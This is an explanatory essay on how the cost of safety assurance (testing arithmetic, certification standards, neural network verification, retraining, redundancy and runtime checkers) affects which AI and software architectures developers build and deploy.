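# How assurance costs shape which AI architectures get built and deployed

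## What is assurance, and how can its cost change a design?

Assurance is the work of producing evidence that justifies confidence in a stated property of a system, most often its safety. Aircraft makers do this work before a new type carries passengers, and so do the firms that build reactor shutdown systems. It takes money and time, and how much depends on the design. One design may need several times as much evidence as another before a regulator or customer will rely on it. This cost can affect whether a finished product goes on sale. It can also change what gets built, because engineers who know the cost at the start of a project may choose a design that is easier to assure over one that would perform better.

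Assurance costs could have a large effect on AI design, because a part that learned its behaviour from data has no written rules for a reviewer to check. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, consists almost entirely of such parts. If its developers had to produce the kind of evidence that aircraft makers produce, they might turn to models whose parts can be tested separately. Or the expense might only keep smaller firms out.

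### The vocabulary

A system's *architecture* is how it divides into parts, what each part does and how the parts connect. In a car with automatic emergency braking, for example, a camera feeds software that recognises obstacles, and that software sends a command to the brakes. For a neural network, architecture also includes the internal structure, such as the number of layers. The car's obstacle-recognition software is probably a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

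The international vocabulary standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025) defines *assurance* as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Engineers also use the word for the work of producing those grounds, which is the sense that matters for cost. In both senses, assurance is about a claim, and a usable claim states the conditions under which it holds. Track tests can support the claim "the car stops for an adult pedestrian in daylight at up to 50 km/h", but no test can support "the car is safe" because it is too vague.

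*Verification* means checking that the system meets its specification, for example that the brakes engage within the specified 200 milliseconds. *Validation* means checking that the system meets the real need, for example that 200 milliseconds is soon enough to avoid hitting a pedestrian. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) points out that machine-learning engineers use "model validation" for the development team's own repeated evaluation of a model during training, whereas software engineers use "validation" for an independent assessment against users' needs. A learned component can therefore pass model validation without ever having been independently assessed against those needs.

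A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for the braking system might list possible failures, give tests and analyses for each, and conclude that the car is safe on dry urban roads. *Certification* is formal acceptance of the evidence. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a literature review, uses a definition in which a third party states in writing that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. A transport authority's approval of a new car model is an example.

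An *assurance level* sets how much evidence the developer must produce, and it is higher when a failure would be worse. From lowest to highest, aviation's development assurance levels (DALs) run from E to A, industrial control's safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4, and the automotive versions (ASILs) from A to D. Software whose failure could bring down an aircraft needs DAL A, while the passengers' film player may need only DAL E.

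### What the developer pays for

Some of the cost of assurance is paid once per design. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey about a tool that checks software by mathematical proof, puts full certification of a complex avionics system at DAL A at more than $25 million and typically five or more years of engineering. Programmers at that level produce between 3 and 12 lines of code a day, at roughly $100 a line. The survey cites these figures to show what proof tools could save, so they are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates. A fixed cost this large is hardest on firms with few sales to spread it over.

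Most of the fixed cost comes from building the argument. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) gives a rule of thumb that reviewing the argument should cost at most a tenth as much as building it. It also warns that developers who start assembling evidence when the system is largely complete will face high costs, and concludes that assembling it is practical only if engineers build the system with the evidence in mind. Developers therefore have to think about the evidence while they can still choose a different architecture.

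Changing a certified system adds to the cost of assurance. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*, reported the experience of a consortium of five avionics firms working with the UK Ministry of Defence. The firms found that, for all but trivial changes, the cost of recertification was related to the size and complexity of the whole system rather than of the change. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the cost of the first certification. The finding comes from the firms' own internal analysis, and Fenn and colleagues used it to argue for a cheaper method, but they describe a familiar consequence, which is that firms save up changes and certify them in batches. If a product costs 10 units to certify and each of five updates costs the same again, its maker spends 60 units on certification over the product's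 life. Such costs put any design that its makers expect to retrain often at a disadvantage.

Delay costs money even when nobody is billed for it. A product that would earn the same amount each year for ten years loses a fifth of those earnings if gathering evidence keeps it off the market for the first two. In a fast-moving field, a rival may also have overtaken it by then.

Developers also give up features, and a safety arrangement can slow software down. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) describes a program that searches for the cheapest safe arrangement of embedded software. One classic arrangement runs a full second copy of a function and continues only while the two copies agree. In the paper's results on a speech-processing benchmark, this arrangement took at least 340 units of time per cycle. Designs that replaced the full copy with a smaller checker brought this down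 to 235.

### A model of the choice

These costs fit into a simple model. A developer compares the available designs and picks the one with the highest net value:

net value = value − development cost − assurance cost at the required level

Assurance cost rises with the level, at a different rate for each design. The table gives invented numbers for three ways to build the same product: a learned design, a hand-written design, and a learned design with a *runtime checker*, a separate part that inspects the learned part's output during operation and can block or replace it.

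| Design | Value | Development cost | Assurance cost (low / medium / high level) | Net value (low / medium / high level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 100 | 20 | 10 / 30 / 90 | 70 / 50 / −10 |
| Hand-written | 70 | 25 | 5 / 10 / 25 | 40 / 35 / 20 |
| Learned with checker | 90 | 35 | 10 / 15 / 30 | 45 / 40 / 25 |

The learned design wins easily at the low level and by less at the medium level. At the high level it loses money, and the checked design wins with 25 against 20 for the hand-written one. The checked design has a value of 90 rather than 100 because a checker will sometimes block an output that was fine. That loss is a feature given up, and the model counts it only under value.

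Before assurance, the learned design is worth 80 and the checked one 55, so the developer will accept up to 25 in extra assurance cost to keep the learned design. The extra cost is 15 at the medium level, which is within that limit, and 60 at the high level, which is well above it. The choice of architecture therefore depends on the difference in assurance cost between designs. A flat charge of 20 on every design would not change the ranking at any level. However, a flat charge of 30 at the high level would push the value of all three designs below zero, and the developer would build nothing.

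Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki's program implements a similar model. It takes the functions as given, so it has no term for value, and it looks for the lowest total of hardware and development cost, using a multiplier that raises development cost with each SIL. Published multipliers vary widely. Software at SIL 3 costs 5.18 times as much as software with no safety requirement in one set of estimates, 5 times as much in a set derived from an aviation standard, and 1.7 times as much in another. Differences that large can change which design is best. In the table, the learned design is the better choice at the high level if its assurance cost there is under 55, so a developer who estimated 90 when the true cost was 30 would have picked the wrong architecture.

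The model also assumes that the developer can buy enough evidence at some price. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, found no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for machine-learned parts and no agreed way to demonstrate their assurance. Where such methods are missing, the developer cannot fill in the entry in the table and has to guess what an authority would accept before spending the money.

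### How developers respond

The most direct response to assurance costs is to simplify the system. The National Research Council argued that a component probably has to be small by modern standards if developers are to gather compelling evidence for it at reasonable cost, and that they should make one or a few small components responsible for each critical property. At $100 a line, a developer who removes 10,000 lines from a DAL A program saves about a million dollars.

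A developer who wants to keep a complicated part can add a monitor to check it. In the aviation arrangement that Fenn and colleagues describe, a simple monitor must meet DAL A, while the complex function needs only something like DAL C. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains that car engineers may similarly split an ASIL D requirement between two elements at ASIL B. Its reasons for doing so include expense and cases where a complex element could not reach ASIL D at all. The saving depends on the monitor being much cheaper to assure than the part it checks, and Fenn and colleagues doubt that this will always hold when that part is a learned one.

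A developer can leave out the learned part altogether, as in the hand-written row of the table, or reuse a design that an authority has already approved. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024) lets a project base its safety case on data from civilian certifiers or other countries and, with a reasoned argument, cut back its own analyses and trials. If the contractor relies on earlier experience with a system, it has to show that the experience still applies to the updated version. Reuse lowers assurance costs because the existing evidence fits the old architecture, which also gives developers a reason to keep that architecture.

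Some developers keep the design and claim less for it. They can narrow the *operating domain*, the conditions under which the system is meant to work, so that the braking system's case covers dry roads but not snow. Or they can keep a person responsible, so that the software only advises. Both options create further assurance work. ASEMS tells projects that rely on such limits to consider how they will enforce them and whether the limits create new hazards. The National Research Council treats people as components of the system. If a system is dependable only when its operators act in certain ways, the evidence should include an estimate of how likely they are to do so. A firm that makes the driver responsible therefore still has to account for how the driver will act, including when tired.

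The last response is not to build the system. The National Research Council expected there would always be some systems that nobody could build to the required level. This response is the hardest to observe, since an abandoned project leaves no product to study.

### When is assurance cost the cause?

A certified product may contain no learned part for reasons unrelated to assurance cost. If we changed two of the invented values, so that the learned design was worth 60 and the checked one 50, the hand-written design would be the best choice at every level, even if assurance cost nothing. An outside observer could not tell that product from one whose design a regulator's demands had forced.

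The proper way to test whether assurance cost changes a design choice is to vary only that cost, holding performance, hardware and everything else fixed, and see whether the choice changes. It does in the original table, where the learned design would be chosen again if the high-level product had the low-level assurance costs.

Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki ran something close to this test in their program. They applied a simple rule, which was to use the safety arrangement that adds the least cost, to nine benchmark problems. On two of them, under tight speed requirements, the rule chose the paired-copy arrangement and produced no workable design. They then changed the prices so that the protected part could go one assurance level lower and developing a second, different version cost extra. With hardware and timing unchanged, the same rule led to the cheapest workable design on all nine.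 The hardware prices are illustrative and no firm was involved, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it does.

Historical comparisons are rougher. The most useful would be between two similar products from one firm, which ships a learned part in the product with a low assurance level and leaves it out of the one with a high level. A rule change with a known date also helps. The current avionics software standard, DO-178C, accepts mathematical proof in place of some testing. If designs that suit proof had spread soon after that change, while processors and algorithms stayed much the same, assurance cost would be a good explanation. Design records can be better still. Under ASEMS, projects are told to develop a safety case for each competing option and to keep the cases for the options they reject, so the reasons for rejection should be on file. An engineer's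 later complaint that certification killed a good idea is weaker evidence, because certification is easy to blame when an idea did not work.

Hardware limits can be mistaken for assurance costs. When Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki allowed fewer processor cores than the cheapest design would have used, less critical functions had to share cores with more critical ones. Every workable optimal design then included some software developed to a higher assurance level than it needed. An auditor would have seen a large assurance bill, even though the shortage of cores caused it.

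A preference for safety itself could also explain a design choice. Engineers may add a checker because it prevents accidents, even if nobody asks them for evidence that the system is safe.

Habit is the hardest alternative explanation for a design choice to rule out. The National Research Council thought that the excellent record of avionics software probably owed much to the industry's safety culture, and Rushby's *Sufficient Evidence?* lists as unknown how far good safety records come from conservatism, culture and experience rather than certification. The two causes also interact. The Council suggested that much of the benefit of the avionics standard of the time may have come from the culture its strict requirements created. An engineer who avoids novel designs out of habit may therefore be responding to what assurance cost twenty years ago. Timing can help distinguish habit from current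 costs, because a firm that weighs costs should change its designs within about a product generation of a rule change, while one that follows custom should take much longer.

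## Why is evidence about a learned component so expensive?

In the invented figures above, assuring the learned design at the high level cost 90, compared with 25 for the hand-written one. Real learned components also cost more to assure. Developers can gather evidence by running a component for long enough, or by examining its internals to show why it should work. For the strictest targets, running any kind of software for long enough takes too much time. Developers of conventional software therefore rely mostly on examining its internals, but most of their methods for doing so don't work on neural networks.

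### How much testing would be enough?

Suppose a component fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a clean run, testers can rule out, at 95% confidence, every value of p that would have made the run less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

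p ≈ 3/n

For example, 3,000 clean trials show that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. The rule also works for hours of operation.

Aviation's usual target for failures that could destroy an aircraft is one failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one unit, or 34 years for 10,000 units running day and night. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the industrial standard IEC 61508 in which SIL 4 requires the same 3 billion hours.

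Good systems can also fail the test. A component that just meets the target, averaging one failure per billion hours, has only a 5% chance of getting through 3 billion hours without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, its failure rate would have to be nearly 60 times lower than the target.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli looked for a way around this and found none. They considered extrapolating from debugging, since the failure rate falls as testers fix bugs. In one experimental program, it fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would need 23 fixes to reach a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Having several separately written versions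 vote would not help either, because testers would need about as long to show that the versions rarely fail together.

This argument applies to all software, so it does not explain why learned components cost more than hand-written ones.

### How conventional software avoids the problem

Aviation authorities accept evidence about how engineers built the software in place of a measured failure rate. Under DO-178C, engineers start from requirements, such as "brake when an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance". They break these into more detailed requirements and link each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The links run both ways, so a reviewer can spot a requirement with no code, or code that isn't linked to any requirement. People other than the author review the requirements, code and tests.

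Engineers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. At DAL A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "brake if an obstacle is near and the car is moving", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. Code that no test reaches is a sign of a missing test or an unwanted function.

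None of this yields a failure rate, and DO-178C warns against inferring one from a software level. The best argument for the method is its record. Daniels and Tudor report that in nearly 30 years, no airliner had been lost in passenger service because software developed to the standard failed to implement its requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe. The method is therefore weakest at the requirements, which are also the weakest point of a learned component.

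### Why the same steps fail for a neural network

Engineers train networks to recognise pedestrians largely because nobody can write a complete requirement for the task in terms of pixels. They supply labelled examples instead, which don't specify what the network should do with inputs that fall between them. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* concludes that the specification must therefore cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. It also points out that a network can behave as it was trained to without doing what its developers intended. In that case, there is no fault in the usual sense for a reviewer to find.

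Without detailed requirements, engineers have little to trace. They can trace and review the program that runs a network, which is short and consists mostly of multiplications and additions, but the same program runs both good and bad networks. The networks differ in their weights, the numbers set by training. A single weight can affect the response to almost any input, so a reviewer cannot normally identify the weights that implement "stop for a cyclist".

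Code coverage is then weak evidence, because a single test image can make the computer execute nearly every line of the program. A tester could set a stricter criterion, such as having every neuron active in some test and inactive in another, but a modest set of images may meet it without checking any particular requirement. Testing every combination of active and inactive neurons is impossible. ACAS Xu, a small research network for aircraft collision avoidance, has 300 neurons and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

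Finally, the behaviour of a learned component can change when its training data change, even if the code does not, so developers need evidence about the data as well. The European aviation regulator EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss maker of flight software, set out the extra work in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024). A hand-written design needs few of the steps they describe. Developers of a learned component prepare and check the data, choose a training method, train the model and evaluate it. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again, since the conversion may change its behaviour. They also need an independent check that they used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.

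Reusing test data also weakens the evidence it provides. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the same test set can invalidate the guarantees unless developers control it carefully. Suppose a team tries 20 models on the same 3,000 images, and each model actually fails on 1 image in 1,000. If the models fail independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. Under the 3/n rule, the team would then claim 95% confidence for a model that is no better than the rest. To avoid this, it has to pay for new test data or limit how many models it tries.

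### What can formal verification prove?

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. For a network that reads road signs, the property might be that the answer stays "stop" when each pixel of a given photograph changes by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. A verification tool passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a neuron computes 2a − b, and a and b both lie between 0 and 1, the result lies between −1 and 2. If the ranges at the last layer guarantee that "stop" has the highest score, the property holds. If they are too wide to tell, the tool splits the problem into cases and tries each one, and each split can double the work.

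An annual competition tracks the progress of these tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest network in the 2026 round was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool proved all 18 properties set for it, which allowed changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image. Tools had also worked on this network in the previous round, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Both reports still call neural network verification an open problem.

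The difficulty depends on a network's type as well as its size. Transformers, the type behind today's language models, are harder to verify than simpler networks. The 2026 benchmark for image transformers used two networks with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which its designers had deliberately made shallow and narrow. The overall winner proved 123 of the 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the transformer benchmark contains few counterexamples that would expose a false proof.

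The properties are also much narrower than what a regulator wants to know. A proof about small changes to 18 photographs does not cover other photographs, or a pedestrian in fog. Proofs cover more when the input has few dimensions. ACAS Xu takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can state properties over whole regions of flight. Three tools settled all 186 of its test problems, with a limit of less than two minutes per problem. Assurance cost therefore favours small networks with few, meaningful inputs.

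Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but they give up accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list some of the best classifiers of this kind for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. With allowed changes of 8/255 per pixel, these networks classified about 57% of the images correctly, compared with more than 95% for ordinary networks. Tools could prove the answer stable and correct for about 35% of the images. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 proof attempts timed out without an answer after 1,000 seconds each, using more than 800 hours of computing in total.

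For language models, the evidence is thinner. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports tests of whether tiny changes to the input could alter the next word predicted by GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. GPT-3, released in 2020, was already about 1,400 times larger. For 40% of 50 samples, the method certified that no change within a radius of 0.002 would alter GPT-2's prediction. The share was 54% before the researchers raised a safety factor from 1.5 to 2 to remove false certificates. They judged the factor by sampling, so the result is weaker than a full proof.

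The tools also need assurance. In the 2026 competition, even the winner gave one wrong answer, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that other programs can check. AI may make such tools cheaper to build. Two developers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and it scored within 3% of the winner.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) argues that users need a low enough probability of failure, and that proving a component will never fail is neither necessary nor realistic. Its method divides the possible inputs into small regions. For each region, it estimates how often real use falls there and what share of the region the network gets wrong. It then multiplies the two estimates and adds up the results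 to get an overall probability of failure. Unlike plain testing, the method uses what robustness tests reveal about the network. However, it depends on a good estimate of real use, and rare conditions are the hardest to estimate.

### Why does retraining repeat the cost?

When a programmer edits one function, the links from requirements to code show which tests and reviews to repeat. Retraining can change every weight at once, so developers cannot tell from the weights which behaviour has changed. A proof about the old weights does not carry over to the new ones. Daniels and Tudor state that any software change also restarts the count of operating hours unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier data. If a firm retrained its model every month and wanted to show a failure rate of one per billion hours for each version, it would need about 4 million units running non-stop.

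Change-impact methods try to work out how much of the old evidence survives. A simple one is to replay recorded inputs through both versions and count how often their outputs differ in a way that matters. On a given input, the new version can fail only if the old one failed too or if the two differ. Therefore

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of differences

The replay takes little human work because nobody has to label the recordings, and people need to examine only the cases where the versions differ. By the 3/n rule, 30 million recorded hours without a difference would put the rate of differences below one in 10 million hours. Verification tools may eventually be able to prove that two versions stay within a set margin of each other. An engineer could specify that property in VNN-LIB 2.0, a format released in 2026 that can describe properties of several networks together.

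These methods save the most work when little has changed. But developers usually retrain a model to change its behaviour, so a large update will produce many differences to examine. Recordings also cannot show what happens after the versions diverge. If the new version steers a car differently, the car's camera will have a different view of the road a second later. Hazard analyses and data requirements can be reused after retraining because they do not depend on the weights, but most of the evidence about the model itself has to be checked or produced again.

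### Can large fleets and simulation make testing affordable?

Many products do not need a failure rate of one in a billion hours, and some developers have thousands of units in use. The 3/n rule gives these results:

| Target: at most one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | One unit | 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 3 hours |
| 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 12.5 days |
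| 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,200 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

A large fleet makes it practical to gather statistical evidence for moderate safety targets. US roads see about one death per 100 million miles, so a driverless-car developer would need 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars' death rate is no higher. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would cover that distance in five months. A small firm with 100 cars would need 41 years.

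The rule assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that units fail independently, and a fleet can break both assumptions. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If 10,000 units had started running it on 1 March 2016, they would have logged 350 million hours without a failure by 28 February 2020. The rule would have put the failure rate below one failure per 100 million hours, but every unit would have failed on 29 February. A learned component could fail in a similar way when it encounters a type of vehicle that did not exist when its developers collected the training data.

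Simulation can add test hours faster than any fleet, and it works best for functions that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could support even their strictest target. At the same speed per test, a flight-control system that handles ten inputs a second would need over a million years. Modern computers can shorten this by running many tests in parallel, but a simulator may misrepresent the world. If it gets dangerous conditions wrong once per million hours of real driving, no number of simulated hours can show a failure rate below that. Developers have to measure the simulator's error rate against real driving, where the 3/n rule applies again.

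The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. To show that it gives dangerous instructions in fewer than one in a million ordinary conversations, a developer needs 3 million test conversations in which it never does. A large firm can afford the computing, but it also needs a reliable way to judge 3 million answers. And the result would hold only for ordinary users. Someone who wants dangerous instructions will search for prompts that make the model fail, and the developer can learn little from a random sample of conversations about how long that search would take.

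## When does splitting a system make it cheaper to assure?

Developers who cannot test a whole system for billions of hours can try testing its parts instead. A part that is allowed to fail once in a million trials needs only a few million trials to assess. If the system fails only when several such parts fail at once, its failure rate could be far lower than theirs, and developers would not have to measure it directly. How much testing this saves depends on how often the parts fail together.

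### The argument for separate parts

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) set out the mathematical case for splitting a system in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. Both worked for Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance systems built from separate modules, so they had a commercial interest in the conclusion. They start with an *end-to-end model*, one learned model that maps raw input, such as camera images, directly to steering and braking. If the model may fail on at most a share e of inputs, validating it takes on the order of 1/e examples, in line with the 3/n rule.

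A *modular system* has parts with defined interfaces, which engineers can test separately. Suppose a car hits a vehicle ahead only if three detectors, using a camera, radar and a laser, all miss it. If they fail independently, the chance of all three failing is the product of their failure rates. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow for a little dependence. They call a part c-approximately independent if the failure of the parts before it makes its own failure at most c times as likely as usual. For T parts with failure rates p₁ to p_T, this gives

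chance that all fail ≤ cᵀ × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

With three parts that each fail once in a million and c = 1.1, the bound is 1.1³ × 10⁻¹⁸, or about 1.3 in 10¹⁸. If testers run about 4 million examples and no part fails on any of them, they can be 95% confident of all three failure rates at once. Testing an end-to-end model to the same standard would take more than 2 × 10¹⁸ examples. However, the modular developer has to label the right answer for every part, while an end-to-end model needs labels only for the final output.

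The product applies only when every part must fail for the system to fail. Many modules form a chain, in which one failure is enough. If the detectors miss a pedestrian, the software that plans the car's path cannot make up for it. Three modules that each fail once in a million can bring the chain's failure rate to 3 in a million. For a full system, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add up the modules' failure rates, double the sum, and add the chance that the system fails while every module works, for example because a tyre bursts. They assume this chance is close to zero.

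They also have to justify a low value of c. In their example, an accident requires both a missed detection and a vehicle in a dangerous position. They argue that a vehicle in a dangerous position is close, and so easier to detect, and that unusual vehicles appear more often at the roadside than directly ahead. This is plausible for ordinary traffic, but a lorry lying on its side across the lane is both dangerous and hard to recognise. Once a detector handles ordinary traffic well, such exceptions may make up most of the remaining risk.

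Splitting can also save money without any assumption of independence. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) models a car that drives along a straight road at constant speed and brakes for stationary objects. The expected number of collisions is the expected number of objects multiplied by the chance that the car fails to stop for one. If there is one object every 10,000 km and the car fails to stop for one in 10,000, it will average one collision per 100 million km. Showing this on the road would take 300 million km without a collision. A developer could instead stage 30,000 approaches to objects and drive far enough to count how often objects appear. If the car moves to a region with more debris, the developer can repeat the count and keep much of the evidence about braking. The method works only if the staged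 objects resemble the real ones, and Vaicenavicius and colleagues present their road as a teaching example rather than a realistic one.

### Do separate parts fail independently?

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested independence directly. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

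Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been about 127, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

The results also give values of c for particular pairs. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed 936 times. If they had failed independently, they would probably have shared no failures. Instead, version 20 failed every time version 8 did, which makes c about 1,070 for this pair. Many other pairs shared no failures, but a developer who had commissioned only two programs would not have known which kind of pair to expect. If two parts that each fail once in a million overlapped as completely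 as versions 8 and 20, c would be a million, and the combination would be no safer than one part alone.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Some students forgot, for example, that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there. A camera and a radar differ more from each other than two programs written from one specification do, so their value of c may be much lower, though heavy rain can still degrade both.

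AI agents make shared mistakes too when they write programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents had written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. In many programs, the agent had confused the smallest circle that contains three points with the circle that passes through them. Redundancy still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that voted on the answer failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. A second or third version can therefore be worth having even when the developer cannot calculate its benefit by multiplying failure rates.

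Testing cannot show that a particular set of parts is independent at the strictest reliability targets. Butler and Finelli (1991) explain why in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, an earlier version of their 1993 paper. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, 1,000 times as often, there is still a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure in a century of continuous testing. The testers would probably conclude that the programs were independent and underestimate the risk by a factor of 1,000.

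### Why does it help if one part is simple?

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying probabilities is valid. Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that an assessor could take seriously the claim that its design has no dangerous faults.

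Littlewood and Rushby put an upper limit on the chance that both systems fail on a demand by multiplying the chance that the complex system fails by the chance that the simple one has any dangerous fault. A simple system without such a fault shuts down the reactor whatever the complex one does. In the worst case, which they assume, a faulty one fails whenever the complex system does. They can multiply the two chances because whether the fault exists does not depend on which demand arrives. If assessors are 99% confident that the simple system has no dangerous faults, and the complex one fails on one demand in 1,000, both fail on at most one demand in 100,000.

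The 99% is a judgement based on proofs, reviews and tests, and the result is only as good as that judgement. But the developer no longer has to show that two complicated programs make different mistakes. They can instead concentrate on gathering evidence about the simple part, where examining the internals works best.

### The runtime checker

A *runtime checker* applies the same idea to a system that runs continuously. A performer, which may be a neural network, controls the system, while a checker monitors the performer's commands and the system's state. If the checker finds that a command would lead to danger, it hands control to a fallback, such as a routine that stops a car. Engineers call one common version the *simplex* architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) credits to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. Lecture slides on Sha's paper, *Using simplicity to control complexity*, describe the Boeing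 777 as an example, with a sophisticated new flight controller and a second one based on the older 747.

The performer can even be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet. An automatic collision-avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2022).

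The checker can be simple because it only has to test whether the fallback could still keep the system safe, not find the best command. It must act before the fallback becomes useless. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no fallback can save it. A car travelling at 20 metres a second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the brakes take a tenth of a second to respond, the checker must intervene when the gap reaches 27 metres. A programmer can write that rule in a few lines, and reviewers can trace each line to a requirement.

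Now suppose the performer makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the checker misses one such error in 1,000:

10⁻⁴ per hour × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

The system fails once in 10 million hours. However, the miss rate that matters is the rate on the performer's own errors, which may be much higher than the rate in other tests. Suppose performer and checker share a camera and a tenth of the performer's errors happen when low sun blinds it. The checker will then miss about one error in ten:

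10⁻⁴ per hour × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁵ per hour

Sharing the camera makes the system fail 100 times as often. The fallback can fail too. If the checker misses one error in 1,000 and the fallback fails one time in 100, the system's failure rate is 10⁻⁴ × (0.001 + 0.01) per hour, or about one failure per 900,000 hours.

Measuring the miss rate can take as much testing as the arrangement was meant to avoid. By the 3/n rule, the checker must catch 3,000 errors without a miss to show that it misses at most one in 1,000. A performer that makes one error every 10,000 hours needs 30 million hours to produce that many, which is as long as it would take to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for the whole system directly. The arrangement therefore reduces testing only if developers can prove the checker correct or create the errors artificially. Artificial errors have to resemble real ones, and a team will not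 include errors caused by conditions it never thought of, such as low sun.

Splitting a system can make it cheaper to retrain the performer. Hobbs and colleagues say that developers need not verify the safety mechanism again when they change the performer. This holds if the developers have proved that the checker and fallback keep the system safe whatever the performer commands. If they have only measured how many of the old performer's errors the checker catches, they have to measure again, because the new performer may make different errors.

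### What do false alarms cost?

A developer can lower the miss rate by making the checker more cautious, but it will then intervene more often when nothing is wrong. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA, put both kinds of error into one formula for an aircraft with a monitor:

risk ≤ (cost of an accident × rate of aircraft failures × share the monitor misses) + (cost of a false alarm × rate of false alarms)

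They suggest that the monitor could miss up to roughly one failure in ten if the rest of the aircraft were already very safe. If they allow each aircraft one false alarm a year, the false-alarm rate has to stay below about one per 10,000 hours. They call meeting both limits demanding. They also warn against treating false alarms as harmless because the pilot can override them, since pilots may then ignore real warnings.

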